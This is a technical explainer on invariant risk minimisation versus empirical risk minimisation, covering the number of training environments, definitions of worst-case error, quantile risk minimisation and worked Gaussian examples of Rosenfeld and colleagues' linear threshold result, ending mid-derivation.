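# Invariant risk minimisation and the number of training environments: worst-case test error compared with empirical risk minimisation

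## What is invariant risk minimisation, and how does it differ from ordinary training?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, with the aim of making it also work on sources absent from the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as an alternative to ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. The two methods differ when a cue that predicts the right answer throughout training is missing elsewhere or predicts the wrong answer there.

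### Cows, camels and environments

The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can score well using the background alone, but it then misses a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows this failure in a commercial image tagger, which returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in an alpine pasture, but returned water, beach and seashore, and no cow, for one on a shoreline. The paper also tested a classifier trained on pictures from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% of images wrong at those ten cameras and 41% wrong at nine others, although the region and the species were the same.

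Image models have improved greatly since 2018 but still have this weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on images with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in full sunshine when the question was about the weather. Accuracy was roughly 30 to 50 percentage points lower than on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues collected their cues from GPT-4o's mistakes, so the gap shows that such cues mislead models but is little evidence of how often they occur in practice.

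An *environment* (or domain) is a data source with its own distribution of inputs X and labels Y, such as one camera, one hospital or one country. Each training example is marked with its environment, and E is the number of training environments. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e, written Rₑ(f), is its expected loss there. The loss scores a single prediction against the true label (squared error for numbers, cross-entropy for classes). *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data. This works well if the test data follow the same distribution. An *out-of-distribution* test uses data from an environment that was not in the training set, and Arjovsky and colleagues aim for low risk in the worst such environment.

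ERM favours using the background because doing so lowers training error. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, explains that a network can reach zero training error by classing green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorising the few exceptions. Pooling the data also removes the evidence against this shortcut. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. That difference is the only sign in the data that grass is an unreliable guide, and mixing the two sets in equal parts leaves only the average, 85%. Researchers routinely mix data this way. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the writers so that training and test data would look alike.

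### The idea from causal inference

IRM took its central idea from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding the causes of a target variable Y, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If an experimenter disturbs any variable other than Y, the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same, but the relation between Y and other variables, such as its effects, may change. The method uses this fact to find the causes. It tests whether each subset of the measured variables has the same relation to Y in all environments, and rejects those that fail. Variables common to all the remaining subsets count as causes, with a controlled rate of error. With only one environment, the method identifies no causes, because the empty subset passes the test. Extra environments can only lengthen the list of causes that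 the data can identify.

Testing every subset is feasible only for a few variables, because thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. In a photograph, the variables are pixels, none of which causes the label "cow" in any useful sense. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore kept the test of invariance but applied it to learned features instead of subsets of the given variables.

### The IRM objective

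An IRM model has two parts. The *featurizer* Φ turns an input into features, and a classifier w sits on top and turns the features into a prediction (the name "classifier" is customary even when the target is a number). The combined predictor is w ∘ Φ: apply Φ, then w. IRM is the constrained problem

minimise over Φ and w:  Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to:  w ∈ arg min over v of Rₑ(v ∘ Φ), for every training environment e.

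The sum runs over the training environments. Without the second line, the problem would be ERM, apart from any weighting by how much data each environment contributes. In the second line, v ranges over all the classifiers that could be applied to the output of Φ, and "arg min" means those with the lowest risk in environment e. The same classifier w must therefore achieve the lowest possible risk in each environment separately, given Φ. A pair Φ, w that satisfies this is *feasible*.

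The background fails the test. If each country has equally many cows and camels, and camels are on sand as often as cows are on grass, the chance that a green picture shows a cow is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Under cross-entropy loss, the best classifier outputs that chance, so no single classifier based on the background is best in both countries. If the loss only counted mistakes, "green means cow" would be the best rule in both, and the background would satisfy the constraint. The animal's shape passes the test if it has the same relation to the label everywhere. Features of this kind are called *invariant features*. Features whose relation to the label changes between environments are called *environmental features*, or spurious features in many papers.

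A featurizer that outputs a constant may also be feasible, since the same classifier can then be optimal in every environment. The risk term in the first line is meant to rule out such useless solutions.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression problem that can be worked out by hand. A cause X₁ is Gaussian with variance s. The target Y is X₁ plus independent noise, also of variance s. A second measurement, X₂, is an effect of Y, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. In both, X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ does, because it is nearly a copy of Y. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ together are 1/(s+1) and s/(s+1), or about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Because these weights differ between environments, a featurizer that passes on both measurements is infeasible. The best weight on X₁ alone is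 1 in both environments, so a featurizer that passes on only X₁ is feasible.

Trained on an equal mixture of the two environments, ERM gives X₁ a weight of about 0.06 and X₂ a weight of about 0.94, with a mean squared error of 0.94. The rule "predict X₁" has a training error of 15, so ERM does not select it. In a new environment with s = 10, where X₂ tracks −Y instead of Y, ERM's error rises to about 74, while the error of "predict X₁" is 10.

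The example also shows that an invariant predictor fits worse wherever the cue still holds. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, illustrate this with the cows. If background and animal match in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant predictor ignores the background. This is the best policy where they never match, but it may lose accuracy wherever they match more than half the time. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested nine text-classification set-ups with planted cues and found that IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ERM on data resembling the training data.

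### Why it is hard to solve, and what IRMv1 does instead

The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for every environment, and each change to Φ changes all of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the result as highly non-convex, so a training algorithm that moves downhill can get stuck far from the best solution. Gu and colleagues proved that, for two environments and a linear model, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero best weights in both environments, even when the exact covariances are known. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do this in general. Their problem involves choosing among observed variables, as in invariant causal prediction, so I think the result suggests that IRM may be similarly hard but does not prove it.

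In practice people train with IRMv1, which Arjovsky and colleagues derived by turning the constraint into a penalty. The obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, behaves badly. As the featurizer shrinks its output for X₂ towards zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger weight on that output, and the penalty jumps when the output reaches zero.

The gradient of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) with respect to w is better behaved. If the risk in each environment is convex in w, as it is for squared error or cross-entropy with a linear classifier, then w is optimal in an environment exactly when this gradient is zero there. The squared length of the gradient is therefore zero in every environment for feasible pairs and positive in at least one environment for all others.

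One loophole remains. Doubling Φ and halving w leaves every prediction unchanged, and by rescaling in this way training could push the penalty towards zero without altering the predictor at all. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ output the prediction itself. This gives IRMv1:

minimise over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1.

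The "dummy" classifier w stays fixed during training. Its gradient in each environment shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the error there.

The weight λ sets the balance between the risk and the penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and IRMv1 is ERM. As λ → ∞, IRMv1 minimises the risk among only those predictors with a zero gradient in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who write the penalty with a full linear classifier instead of a single number, note that λ = ∞ recovers the original constraint when the inner problem is convex. The single number is a weaker check than a search over all classifiers, so IRMv1 can accept predictors that IRM would exclude.

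In the regression example the penalty has a simple form. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient in an environment with variance s is

g(s) = 2 [ s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² ].

At ERM's weights this is +0.59 for s = 10 and −0.59 for s = 20. The two values cancel on the pooled data, which is why ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they no longer cancel. However, the penalty is small compared with the extra training error of "predict X₁", so λ has to exceed about 41 before that rule scores better than ERM's solution.

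### Why more environments should help

The same formula shows what an extra environment contributes. With only one, the condition g(s) = 0 describes an ellipse in the plane of a and b. Every predictor on it is feasible, including the ERM solution for that environment and many predictors that put most of their weight on X₂. With a second value of s, both gradients have to be zero, which requires both the bracket multiplying s and b² to be zero. This leaves b = 0 and a equal to 0 or 1. These solutions correspond to "always predict zero" and "predict X₁", and minimising the risk term selects the correct one, "predict X₁".

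Arjovsky and colleagues expected this to carry over to larger problems. Many combinations of environmental features can look stable across a few environments by coincidence. In the linear case, each new environment adds an equation that the remaining combinations must satisfy, which removes one degree of freedom, until only the invariant features are left. The environments must also differ in the right ways. Two random halves of one dataset are effectively the same environment, and according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a spurious feature will look invariant if whatever drives it doesn't vary across the environments.

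The theorem in the original paper requires a number of training environments that grows with the dimension of the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues considered this requirement pessimistic and reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two were enough in the regression above, but it had only one environmental feature. Photographs and medical records may have thousands, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expected that such data would usually have far fewer environments than environmental dimensions. By 2026 Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's four inventors, was calling the evidence for its superiority over ERM "limited". How many training environments are enough, and does IRM trained on fewer have a lower or higher worst-case error than ERM?

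## How is worst-case error over unseen environments defined and measured?

Whether an IRM predictor has a lower worst-case error than an ERM predictor can depend on which environments count as possible and how many of them researchers test. Researchers use three different quantities for worst-case error. In the definitions, 𝓔 is the set of environments that could occur, and e₁, …, e_K are the K environments in which a researcher tests a predictor f.

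- The *supremum* is the lowest ceiling on Rₑ(f) that holds for every e in 𝓔. It replaces the maximum because the error may approach a limit without ever reaching it.
- The *sampled maximum* is the largest of the K measured errors.
- The *average* is the mean of the K measured errors. If the environments are random draws from some distribution Q, it estimates the expected error in the next draw.

The theory of IRM concerns the supremum of risk over environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues explicitly aim for low worst-case risk rather than low expected risk. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes IRM's constraint as aimed at a minimax problem (making the largest risk as small as possible), whereas ERM is usually seen as minimising expected risk. Each measure therefore favours the method designed to minimise it.

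### A worked example

In a version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' Gaussian model with one invariant feature, z_c, and one environmental feature, z_e, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the two features are independent Gaussians. The invariant feature has mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. The environmental feature has mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², and μ_e changes between environments.

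A linear classifier predicts the sign of a·z_c + b·z_e, so it errs when y(a·z_c + b·z_e) is negative. That product is Gaussian with mean aμ_c + bμ_e and variance a²σ_c² + b²σ_e², which gives

error = F( −(aμ_c + bμ_e) / √(a²σ_c² + b²σ_e²) ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

If μ_c, σ_c and σ_e are all 1, a classifier with a = 1 and b = 0 has an error of F(−1), about 0.16, in every environment, because it ignores the environmental feature. If b is positive, the error approaches 1 as μ_e goes to minus infinity, and if b is negative, it approaches 1 as μ_e goes to infinity. So if μ_e can take any value, the supremum of the error is 1 for any non-zero b, however small. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the classifier does worse than a coin toss only where μ_e is below −100, but its supremum is the same as that of a classifier that uses only the environmental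 feature.

Restricting 𝓔 changes which classifier has the smallest worst-case error, so a worst-case claim means little without a definition of 𝓔. If μ_e always lies between 1 and 3, the best choice is a = b = 1, whose largest error is F(−√2), about 0.08, or half that of the invariant classifier. In this example the optimal invariant predictor is minimax only if the allowed values of μ_e include zero or lie on both sides of it.

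Now suppose μ_e varies between environments as a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the feature keeps its usual sign in about 98% of environments. The table compares the invariant classifier with one that has a = 1 and b = 0.5. The sampled maxima are medians, so half of all samples would have a higher maximum.

| Measure of error | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over environments | 0.16 | 0.05 |
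| Maximum over 5 sampled environments | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Maximum over 300 sampled environments | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Supremum, μ_e unrestricted | 0.16 | 1 |

The classifier that uses the environmental feature is more likely than not to have the lower sampled maximum error with 17 or fewer test environments, but the invariant classifier is more likely to have it with 18 or more. The sampling distribution matters as much as K. If μ_e varied around −2 instead of 2, five environments would typically be enough to show an error of 0.69.

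### What a sample of environments can miss

If a researcher draws K environments independently, the chance of including at least one from the worst 1% is 1 − 0.99^K, with or without a Gaussian model. That chance is about 5% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 100, and it reaches 95% only at about K = 300. Few real datasets have close to 300 environments. One of the larger ones is iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera pictures used in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022). Its 48 test cameras would give a 38% chance.

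A small sample of environments tends to understate the worst-case error, while measurement noise tends to overstate it. Suppose a predictor has a true error of 0.16 in each of 1,000 environments and is tested on 1,000 examples in each. Each measured error has a standard error of about 0.012, and the largest of the 1,000 will typically be more than three standard errors above 0.16. The reported worst case would be about 0.20, even though the true error is the same in every environment. With 100 examples per environment, it would be about 0.29.

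Sampling noise inflates the measured worst-case error most when a predictor has the same true error in every environment, because any environment can then have the highest measured error by chance. The bias is small when one environment is clearly the worst. Noise therefore most inflates the measured error of the kind of predictor that IRM is designed to find. In a Gaussian simulation, calculating the error with the closed-form formula avoids this problem because it requires no test examples.

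Research on algorithmic fairness has the same difficulty when comparing groups of people. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that many common measures of the gaps between groups are biased estimators. On one real dataset, the gaps were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this bias. The problem is extreme in OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules that Eastwood and colleagues also used, which has 43,793 test environments with an average of 3.6 molecules each. ERM's mean loss there was 0.05 and its worst was 16. With so few examples per environment, the worst loss may reflect a handful of hard molecules more than a failure to transfer.

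In regression, environments can also differ in how predictable the target is. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the noisiest environment can have the largest squared error whichever predictor is used. They offer *regret* as a correction, which is the risk in an environment minus the lowest risk that any predictor of the same class achieves there.

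### How researchers build test environments

The simplest way to test a predictor on unseen environments is to draw them from the distribution that produced the training ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental dimensions. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental features 99.8%. Such a test shows how a predictor will do in a typical new environment. However, a predictor that relies on the environmental features will pass easily unless those features sometimes fail within that distribution and the sample is large enough to include a failure.

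Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the same data with the environmental means negated, so that every environmental feature pointed to the wrong label. Chen and colleagues use the same construction in their theory, pairing each training environment with a test environment that has the same covariances and the opposite environmental mean. In the worked example, with b = 0.5 and μ_e = 2, negation raises the error from 0.04 to 0.50. The test is sensitive to reliance on environmental features, but the error stays below the supremum of 1 because the reversed means are only as large as the training means. The test is also artificial, since a real change of hospital or camera rarely reverses every misleading cue at once.

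In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) shuffle the environmental features across test examples, while each example keeps its own invariant features. This removes the environmental features' relation to the label but preserves their overall distribution. In the worked example, half the test examples then receive a feature value from their own class and half from the opposite class, so the error is the mean of the ordinary and reversed errors, or 0.27. This figure stays below 0.5 as long as the classifier uses the invariant feature in the right direction. Shuffling can therefore detect reliance on environmental features but can't show the worse-than-chance errors that a reversal causes. Aubin and colleagues apply the shuffle within the training environments and plot the average error over them, so their curves don't show the highest error among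 sampled environments.

With real data, researchers usually hide one environment and train on the others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that repeats this for each environment in turn and averages the results. Most of its datasets contain real rather than simulated shifts, but five have only four or six environments, which Eastwood and colleagues consider too few for a meaningful comparison of worst cases.

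A left-out environment may not test for the failure that IRM addresses. According to *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, DomainBed's real datasets contain no explicit spurious correlations, and a widely used set of satellite images tests on later years instead of reversing a correlation found in training. Success on one left-out environment also may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controlled for performance on familiar data and found that a language model's scores could be strongly correlated on one pair of unfamiliar test sets but negatively correlated on another.

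The score also depends on which environments remain for training. The task in Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues made from handwritten digits, is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's shape gives the right class 75% of the time. Its colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in two environments, but only 10% of the time in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results with a fourth environment added to these three. The worst accuracy stayed far below the median when colour was right 70% of the time in the added environment, but came much closer to the median when the correlation between colour and class was reversed there.

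### How the choice of λ can decide the comparison

Choosing IRMv1's penalty weight, λ, requires data, and the obvious source is held-out examples from the training environments. The environmental features still predict the target in those examples, so the most accurate model on them will often have λ near zero, which is in effect ERM. In the earlier regression example, choosing λ this way would reject the invariant rule every time.

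Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect by training each algorithm with 20 random settings and choosing among the results in three ways. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of test environment.

| Data used to choose the settings | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 36.3% | 34.2% |
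| Examples from the test environment | 70.2% | 58.5% |

IRM's lead over ERM ranges from nothing to almost 12 percentage points, although the algorithms are the same throughout. Leaving out each training environment in turn imitates the real test, but Colored MNIST has only two training environments once one serves as the test. The method therefore trains each candidate on a single environment, where IRM's constraint can't separate invariant from environmental features. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain, the method also assumes that environments come from a common distribution and seeks the best expected performance over it. That is a different aim from minimising worst-case error.

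They call selection on the test environment an *oracle* and reject it as a valid benchmark, because a real user has no labelled data from the place where the model will fail. I read the oracle result as evidence of what IRM can reach with a well-chosen λ, and the first row of the table as closer to what a user would get. Later papers also describe the difficulty of selecting a model without test data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that models with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test environment, and attributed this to the spurious correlation in the validation set. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses training-environment validation to avoid leaking test data, but acknowledges that it may not be the best guide.

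Simulations also differ in how they choose settings. Aubin and colleagues used unshuffled validation data from the training environments, which favours models that use the environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. They used one combination that gave reasonable results in all five of their runs, so their experiment tests IRM when it is well tuned.

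### The case against the pure worst case

Eastwood and colleagues object to the supremum as a target. Without limits on how environments may differ, nobody can minimise it from a finite number of them, and a predictor built for the worst imaginable environment gives up accuracy everywhere else to guard against something that may never happen. The average has the opposite fault, because it can hide very poor results in a large minority of environments. They propose a target in between, *quantile risk minimisation*. It assumes a distribution Q over environments and solves

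minimise t over f and t, subject to: Pr( Rₑ(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α, for e drawn from Q.

A predictor that achieves t = 0.2 at α = 0.9 has a risk of at most 0.2 in at least 90% of new environments. At α = 0.5 the target is the median environment. At α = 1 the target is again the worst case, excluding environments with probability zero.

Since Q is unknown, the algorithm computes the predictor's risk in each training environment, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these risks, and adjusts the predictor to lower the curve's α-quantile. Because it is smoothed, the curve extends beyond the largest risk seen in training. In a simulated regression with 1,000 training environments, the predictor trained for a given α had the lowest test risk at that quantile. As α approached 1, the predictor came to rely only on the cause of the target.

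The worked example shows why the two aims can lead to the same classifier. With μ_e again Gaussian around 2, the 90% quantile of the error is 0.11 for b = 0.5 and 0.16 for the invariant classifier (b = 0). At α = 0.99, the quantile for b = 0.5 is 0.23, so the invariant classifier does better. The best choice is b = 0 once α exceeds 0.977, the share of environments in which the feature keeps its sign.

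On iWildCam, whether IRM or ERM does better depends on how the test losses are summarised. IRM had a higher mean loss over the 48 test cameras (1.53 against 1.31 for ERM) and a higher loss on the worst camera (7.46 against 5.25), but a lower loss at the 90% quantile (2.36 against 2.73). Each worst-camera figure comes from a single camera, so that comparison is the least reliable of the three. The corresponding table for the molecule data provides no further evidence, because its IRM quantiles are identical to the iWildCam ones, evidently through a copying error.

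### The case for a minimax guarantee

Those who want the stronger guarantee can reply that improbable environments are the reason for using IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM already performs reasonably well in new environments that resemble the training ones. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly point out that, in their regression example, a method that minimises the largest training risk works for noise levels between those of the two training environments, whereas IRM's solution works for all noise levels.

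A 95% guarantee over hospitals also has a practical drawback, since it leaves one hospital in twenty without any protection, and that hospital's patients gain nothing from good results elsewhere. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, give a similar example of a diagnostic system that has to work for every new patient. They note that quantile risk minimisation still gives a single answer for each input, which can be poor in some environments, so they let the predictor return a set of possible labels instead. But their own objective is to limit the share of environments in which the predictor misses a fixed standard, and they accept that this share may not reach zero. This puts them closer to Eastwood and colleagues than their talk of worst-case guarantees suggests.

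The most serious difficulty is with the distribution Q, because α has its stated meaning only if training and test environments are drawn independently from the same Q. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is "rarely true in practice", since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest training on 100 randomly chosen American hospitals and deploying to all the others, though the guarantee would not cover a hospital that opens later. Even with perfect sampling, a few environments provide little information about rare ones. In the worked example, where the feature reverses in 2.3% of environments, ten training environments would contain no reversal 79% of the time, and the tail of the fitted curve would then depend on the smoothing method.

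A minimax guarantee requires a stated set of environments but no Q. Freni and colleagues prove one for the set of all mixtures of the training environments, showing that a predictor's largest risk over the mixtures equals its largest risk over the training environments. For ordinary risks, this follows because the risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in the environments it combines. The guarantee holds for any number of training environments. However, if a feature favours the correct label in every training environment, it also does so in every mixture, so the guarantee doesn't cover environments where that feature favours the wrong label. To cover those, a method has to identify the invariant features.

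## What did Rosenfeld and colleagues prove for linear data?

For linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the ideal solution of IRM still relies on environmental features whenever E ≤ d_e, even with unlimited data from each environment. Here E is the number of training environments and d_e is the number of dimensions of the environmental features. They also stated that IRM finds the best invariant predictor once E > d_e. That threshold is off by one when the environments differ in their noise levels, but the number of environments still has to grow linearly with d_e.

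### The Gaussian model

The model is the earlier worked example with two groups of hidden features in place of two single ones. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, and given the label the features are distributed as follows:

invariant features:  z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I), in d_c dimensions

environmental features:  z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I), in d_e dimensions

Here I is the identity matrix, so the features within a group are independent given the label and have equal variances. As before, only the environmental features change between environments, but now σ_e² may change as well as μ_e.

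The learner observes only x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is injective, meaning that no two combinations of features produce the same x. In a photograph, for example, the pixels mix the animal and the background. In the linear case, f, the featurizer and the classifier are all linear, so every feature the model can extract is a weighted sum of z_c and z_e. The learner must find the sums that leave out z_e without knowing in advance which they are.

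The theory assumes unlimited data from each environment and an optimiser that always finds the global minimum. Both assumptions favour IRM, so they strengthen any proof that it fails and weaken any proof that it succeeds.

If a single feature t has mean y·m and variance V, the log-odds of y = +1 given t are 2mt/V plus a constant that depends only on η, so the best weight on t is 2m/V. Applying this to all the invariant features gives the *optimal invariant predictor*, which weights z_c by 2μ_c/σ_c², adds the intercept log(η/(1−η)) and ignores z_e. If the two classes are equally common, its error is F(−‖μ_c‖/σ_c) in every environment, where F is again the standard Gaussian distribution function. The examples below use equally common classes and ‖μ_c‖/σ_c = 1, which gives an error of 15.9%.

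### The threshold

The main result for linear data, Theorem 5.1 of the paper, has one part for each side of the threshold:

- If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some feasible featurizer uses environmental features and has a strictly lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor.
- If E > d_e and the environments satisfy two "non-degeneracy" conditions, every feasible featurizer with a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features.

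A corollary puts the two parts together: IRM's objective reaches its global minimum at the optimal invariant predictor exactly when E exceeds d_e.

With μ_e unrestricted, this would mean that the supremum of ideal IRM's error drops suddenly. It would be 1 up to E = d_e, as it is for any predictor that gives z_e some weight, and then fall to F(−‖μ_c‖/σ_c), which is 15.9% in the examples here. ERM has no such drop. The slope of the pooled logistic risk at zero weight on z_e is proportional to the average of the training means, so ERM ignores z_e only if that average is exactly zero.

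Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that about d − r + d/r environments in general position are sufficient for linear regression, where d is the number of dimensions of x and r is the rank of the featurizer (the number of independent features it outputs). With three invariant and six environmental dimensions, and a featurizer that outputs exactly the three invariant ones, this formula gives nine environments, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues require more than six. The gap is far larger if x has many more dimensions than there are hidden features. For example, if 1,000 hidden features generated images with 150,000 pixel values, the formula would give about 149,000 environments.

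Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticise the older theorem for taking the rank r as given, although nothing in the IRM objective sets it, and for not covering cases with fewer environments than the theorem requires. In its favour, the theorem doesn't assume Gaussian data, so the two required numbers of environments are not directly comparable.

### Why IRM fails with too few environments

The proof constructs an environmental feature that looks invariant. Take a direction p of length 1 in the space of environmental features, and suppose that in every training environment

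p·μ_e = σ_e² μ̃,

with the same number μ̃ each time. The feature p·z_e then has mean y·σ_e²μ̃ and variance σ_e². Its best weight is 2μ̃ in every environment, because the variance cancels. The distribution of the feature may change from one environment to the next, but the ratio of its mean to its variance doesn't, and the best weight depends only on that ratio.

Such a p exists whenever the means are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The condition above is a set of E linear equations in the d_e entries of p. When the means are independent, these equations have a solution for any right-hand side, so one can set μ̃ = 1, solve for p, and rescale the solution to length 1. If E < d_e, there are many solutions, and the shortest one before rescaling gives the largest μ̃. Means drawn at random from a continuous distribution are linearly independent with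 probability 1 if E ≤ d_e.

Now let the featurizer output both z_c and p·z_e. The two are independent given the label, so their log-odds add, and the best classifier in every environment puts weight 2μ_c/σ_c² on z_c and 2μ̃ on p·z_e. This pair of featurizer and classifier is therefore feasible. It also has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, because it makes the best use of p·z_e as well as z_c. IRM chooses the feasible pair with the lowest training risk, so it does not choose the optimal invariant predictor.

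With E training environments, where E is at most d_e, the featurizer can output d_e + 1 − E environmental dimensions without breaking the constraint, which is one more for each environment fewer than d_e. The extra dimensions are at right angles to all the training means. They carry no information about the label in training and get a weight of zero, so the harm comes from p·z_e.

### An example with two environmental features

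Suppose d_e = 2 and the two training environments have means (3, 1) and (1, 3), both with variance 1. The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 gives p·μ_e = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 in both environments, so μ̃ ≈ 2.83 and both have the same best weight on p·z_e, 5.66. Geometrically, p is perpendicular to the line through the two means, and 2.83 is the distance from the origin to that line.

With one invariant feature z_c of mean 1 and variance 1, the log-odds are 2z_c + 4(z_e1 + z_e2), where z_e1 and z_e2 are the two environmental features. The last column of the table gives the error after both environmental means change sign.

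| Features used | Training error | Error with means reversed |
|---|---|---|
| z_c only (optimal invariant predictor) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| z_c and p·z_e (IRM's solution) | 0.13% | 99.0% |
| p·z_e only | 0.23% | 99.8% |

In this example, which has as many environments as environmental dimensions, ERM with the logistic loss gives exactly the same predictor as IRM. Swapping the two environmental coordinates swaps the two environments, so ERM's solution has to weight both coordinates equally. Their sum has the same distribution in both environments, and the best weights for it are the same as in the IRM predictor.

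The constraint also allows a continuous path from the invariant solution to the false one. For a predictor a·z_c + b(z_e1 + z_e2), all feasible values of a and b lie on the ellipse (a − 1)² + 2(b − 2)² = 9. The optimal invariant predictor is at (2, 0) and the false solution is at (2, 4). Between them, the ellipse passes through (4, 2), where the training error is 0.7%. The training error falls all the way along this path, so an optimiser that started at the invariant solution could lower its training risk without ever breaking the constraint.

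If the second environment had a variance of 2 instead of 1, a false direction would still exist, but it would shift to about (0.20, 0.98) and μ̃ would drop to 1.57. Different noise levels across environments change which feature looks invariant, but they cannot eliminate the false direction when E ≤ d_e.

### What a third environment adds

Adding a third environment with mean (2, −1) and variance 1 makes the false solution infeasible. The old direction p gives p·μ_e = 0.71 there, so the best weight on p·z_e would be 1.41, compared with 5.66 in the first two environments.

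No other direction can replace it. When the variances are equal, any environmental features that the featurizer outputs must have the same mean in all three environments. The featurizer must therefore ignore the differences between the means, (2, −2) and (1, 2). These two vectors span the whole plane, so only a featurizer that ignores z_e entirely meets this condition. IRM now returns the optimal invariant predictor. ERM still uses the environmental features because the three means average to (2, 1).

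A third environment does not always help. If its mean were (2, 2), halfway between the first two, p·μ_e would again be 2.83 and the false solution would remain feasible. Adding more environments with means on the same line would not rule it out either. The training environments therefore have to vary in every direction in which the environmental features could mislead, and a large E does not ensure this.

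The paper can call its conditions mild because exact coincidences of this kind have probability zero in the model, but near-coincidences are still a problem in practice. With a third mean of (2, 2.1), the best weight on p·z_e would be 5.80 instead of 5.66. That difference is enough to rule out the false solution under the exact constraint, but it could easily be too small to do so with a finite penalty or a limited sample.

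### The boundary case, E = d_e + 1

The proof of success depends on the two non-degeneracy conditions, and they don't fit together. The first is that no mean is an affine combination of the others, that is, a weighted sum with weights adding to 1. The second concerns the variances. If the mean of environment a is a weighted sum of the other means with weights αᵢ, form the ratio

(σ_a² − Σ αᵢσᵢ²) / (1 − Σ αᵢ).

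The second condition requires this ratio to differ between at least two environments.

When E = d_e + 1, the first condition leaves exactly one linear relation among the means, c₁μ₁ + … + c_Eμ_E = 0, up to a constant factor. Solving it for μ_a gives αᵢ = −cᵢ/c_a, and the ratio becomes Σcᵢσᵢ² / Σcᵢ, with both sums over all the environments. This value doesn't depend on which environment is chosen as a, so the second condition can't hold. With more than d_e + 1 environments, the first condition fails if read literally, because among any d_e + 2 points in d_e dimensions at least one is an affine combination of the others. Rosenfeld and colleagues presumably meant it to apply to each group of d_e + 1 environments.

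A more direct argument gives the correct count. Write the whole predictor as a·z_c + q·z_e, where a and q are the total weights on the two groups. If the pair is feasible, the best coefficient on this output must be 1 in every environment, since otherwise rescaling the classifier would lower the risk somewhere. By the formula 2m/V, the variance of the output must then be twice its mean, which rearranges to

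σ_e²‖q‖² − 2q·μ_e = k,  where k = 2a·μ_c − σ_c²‖a‖².

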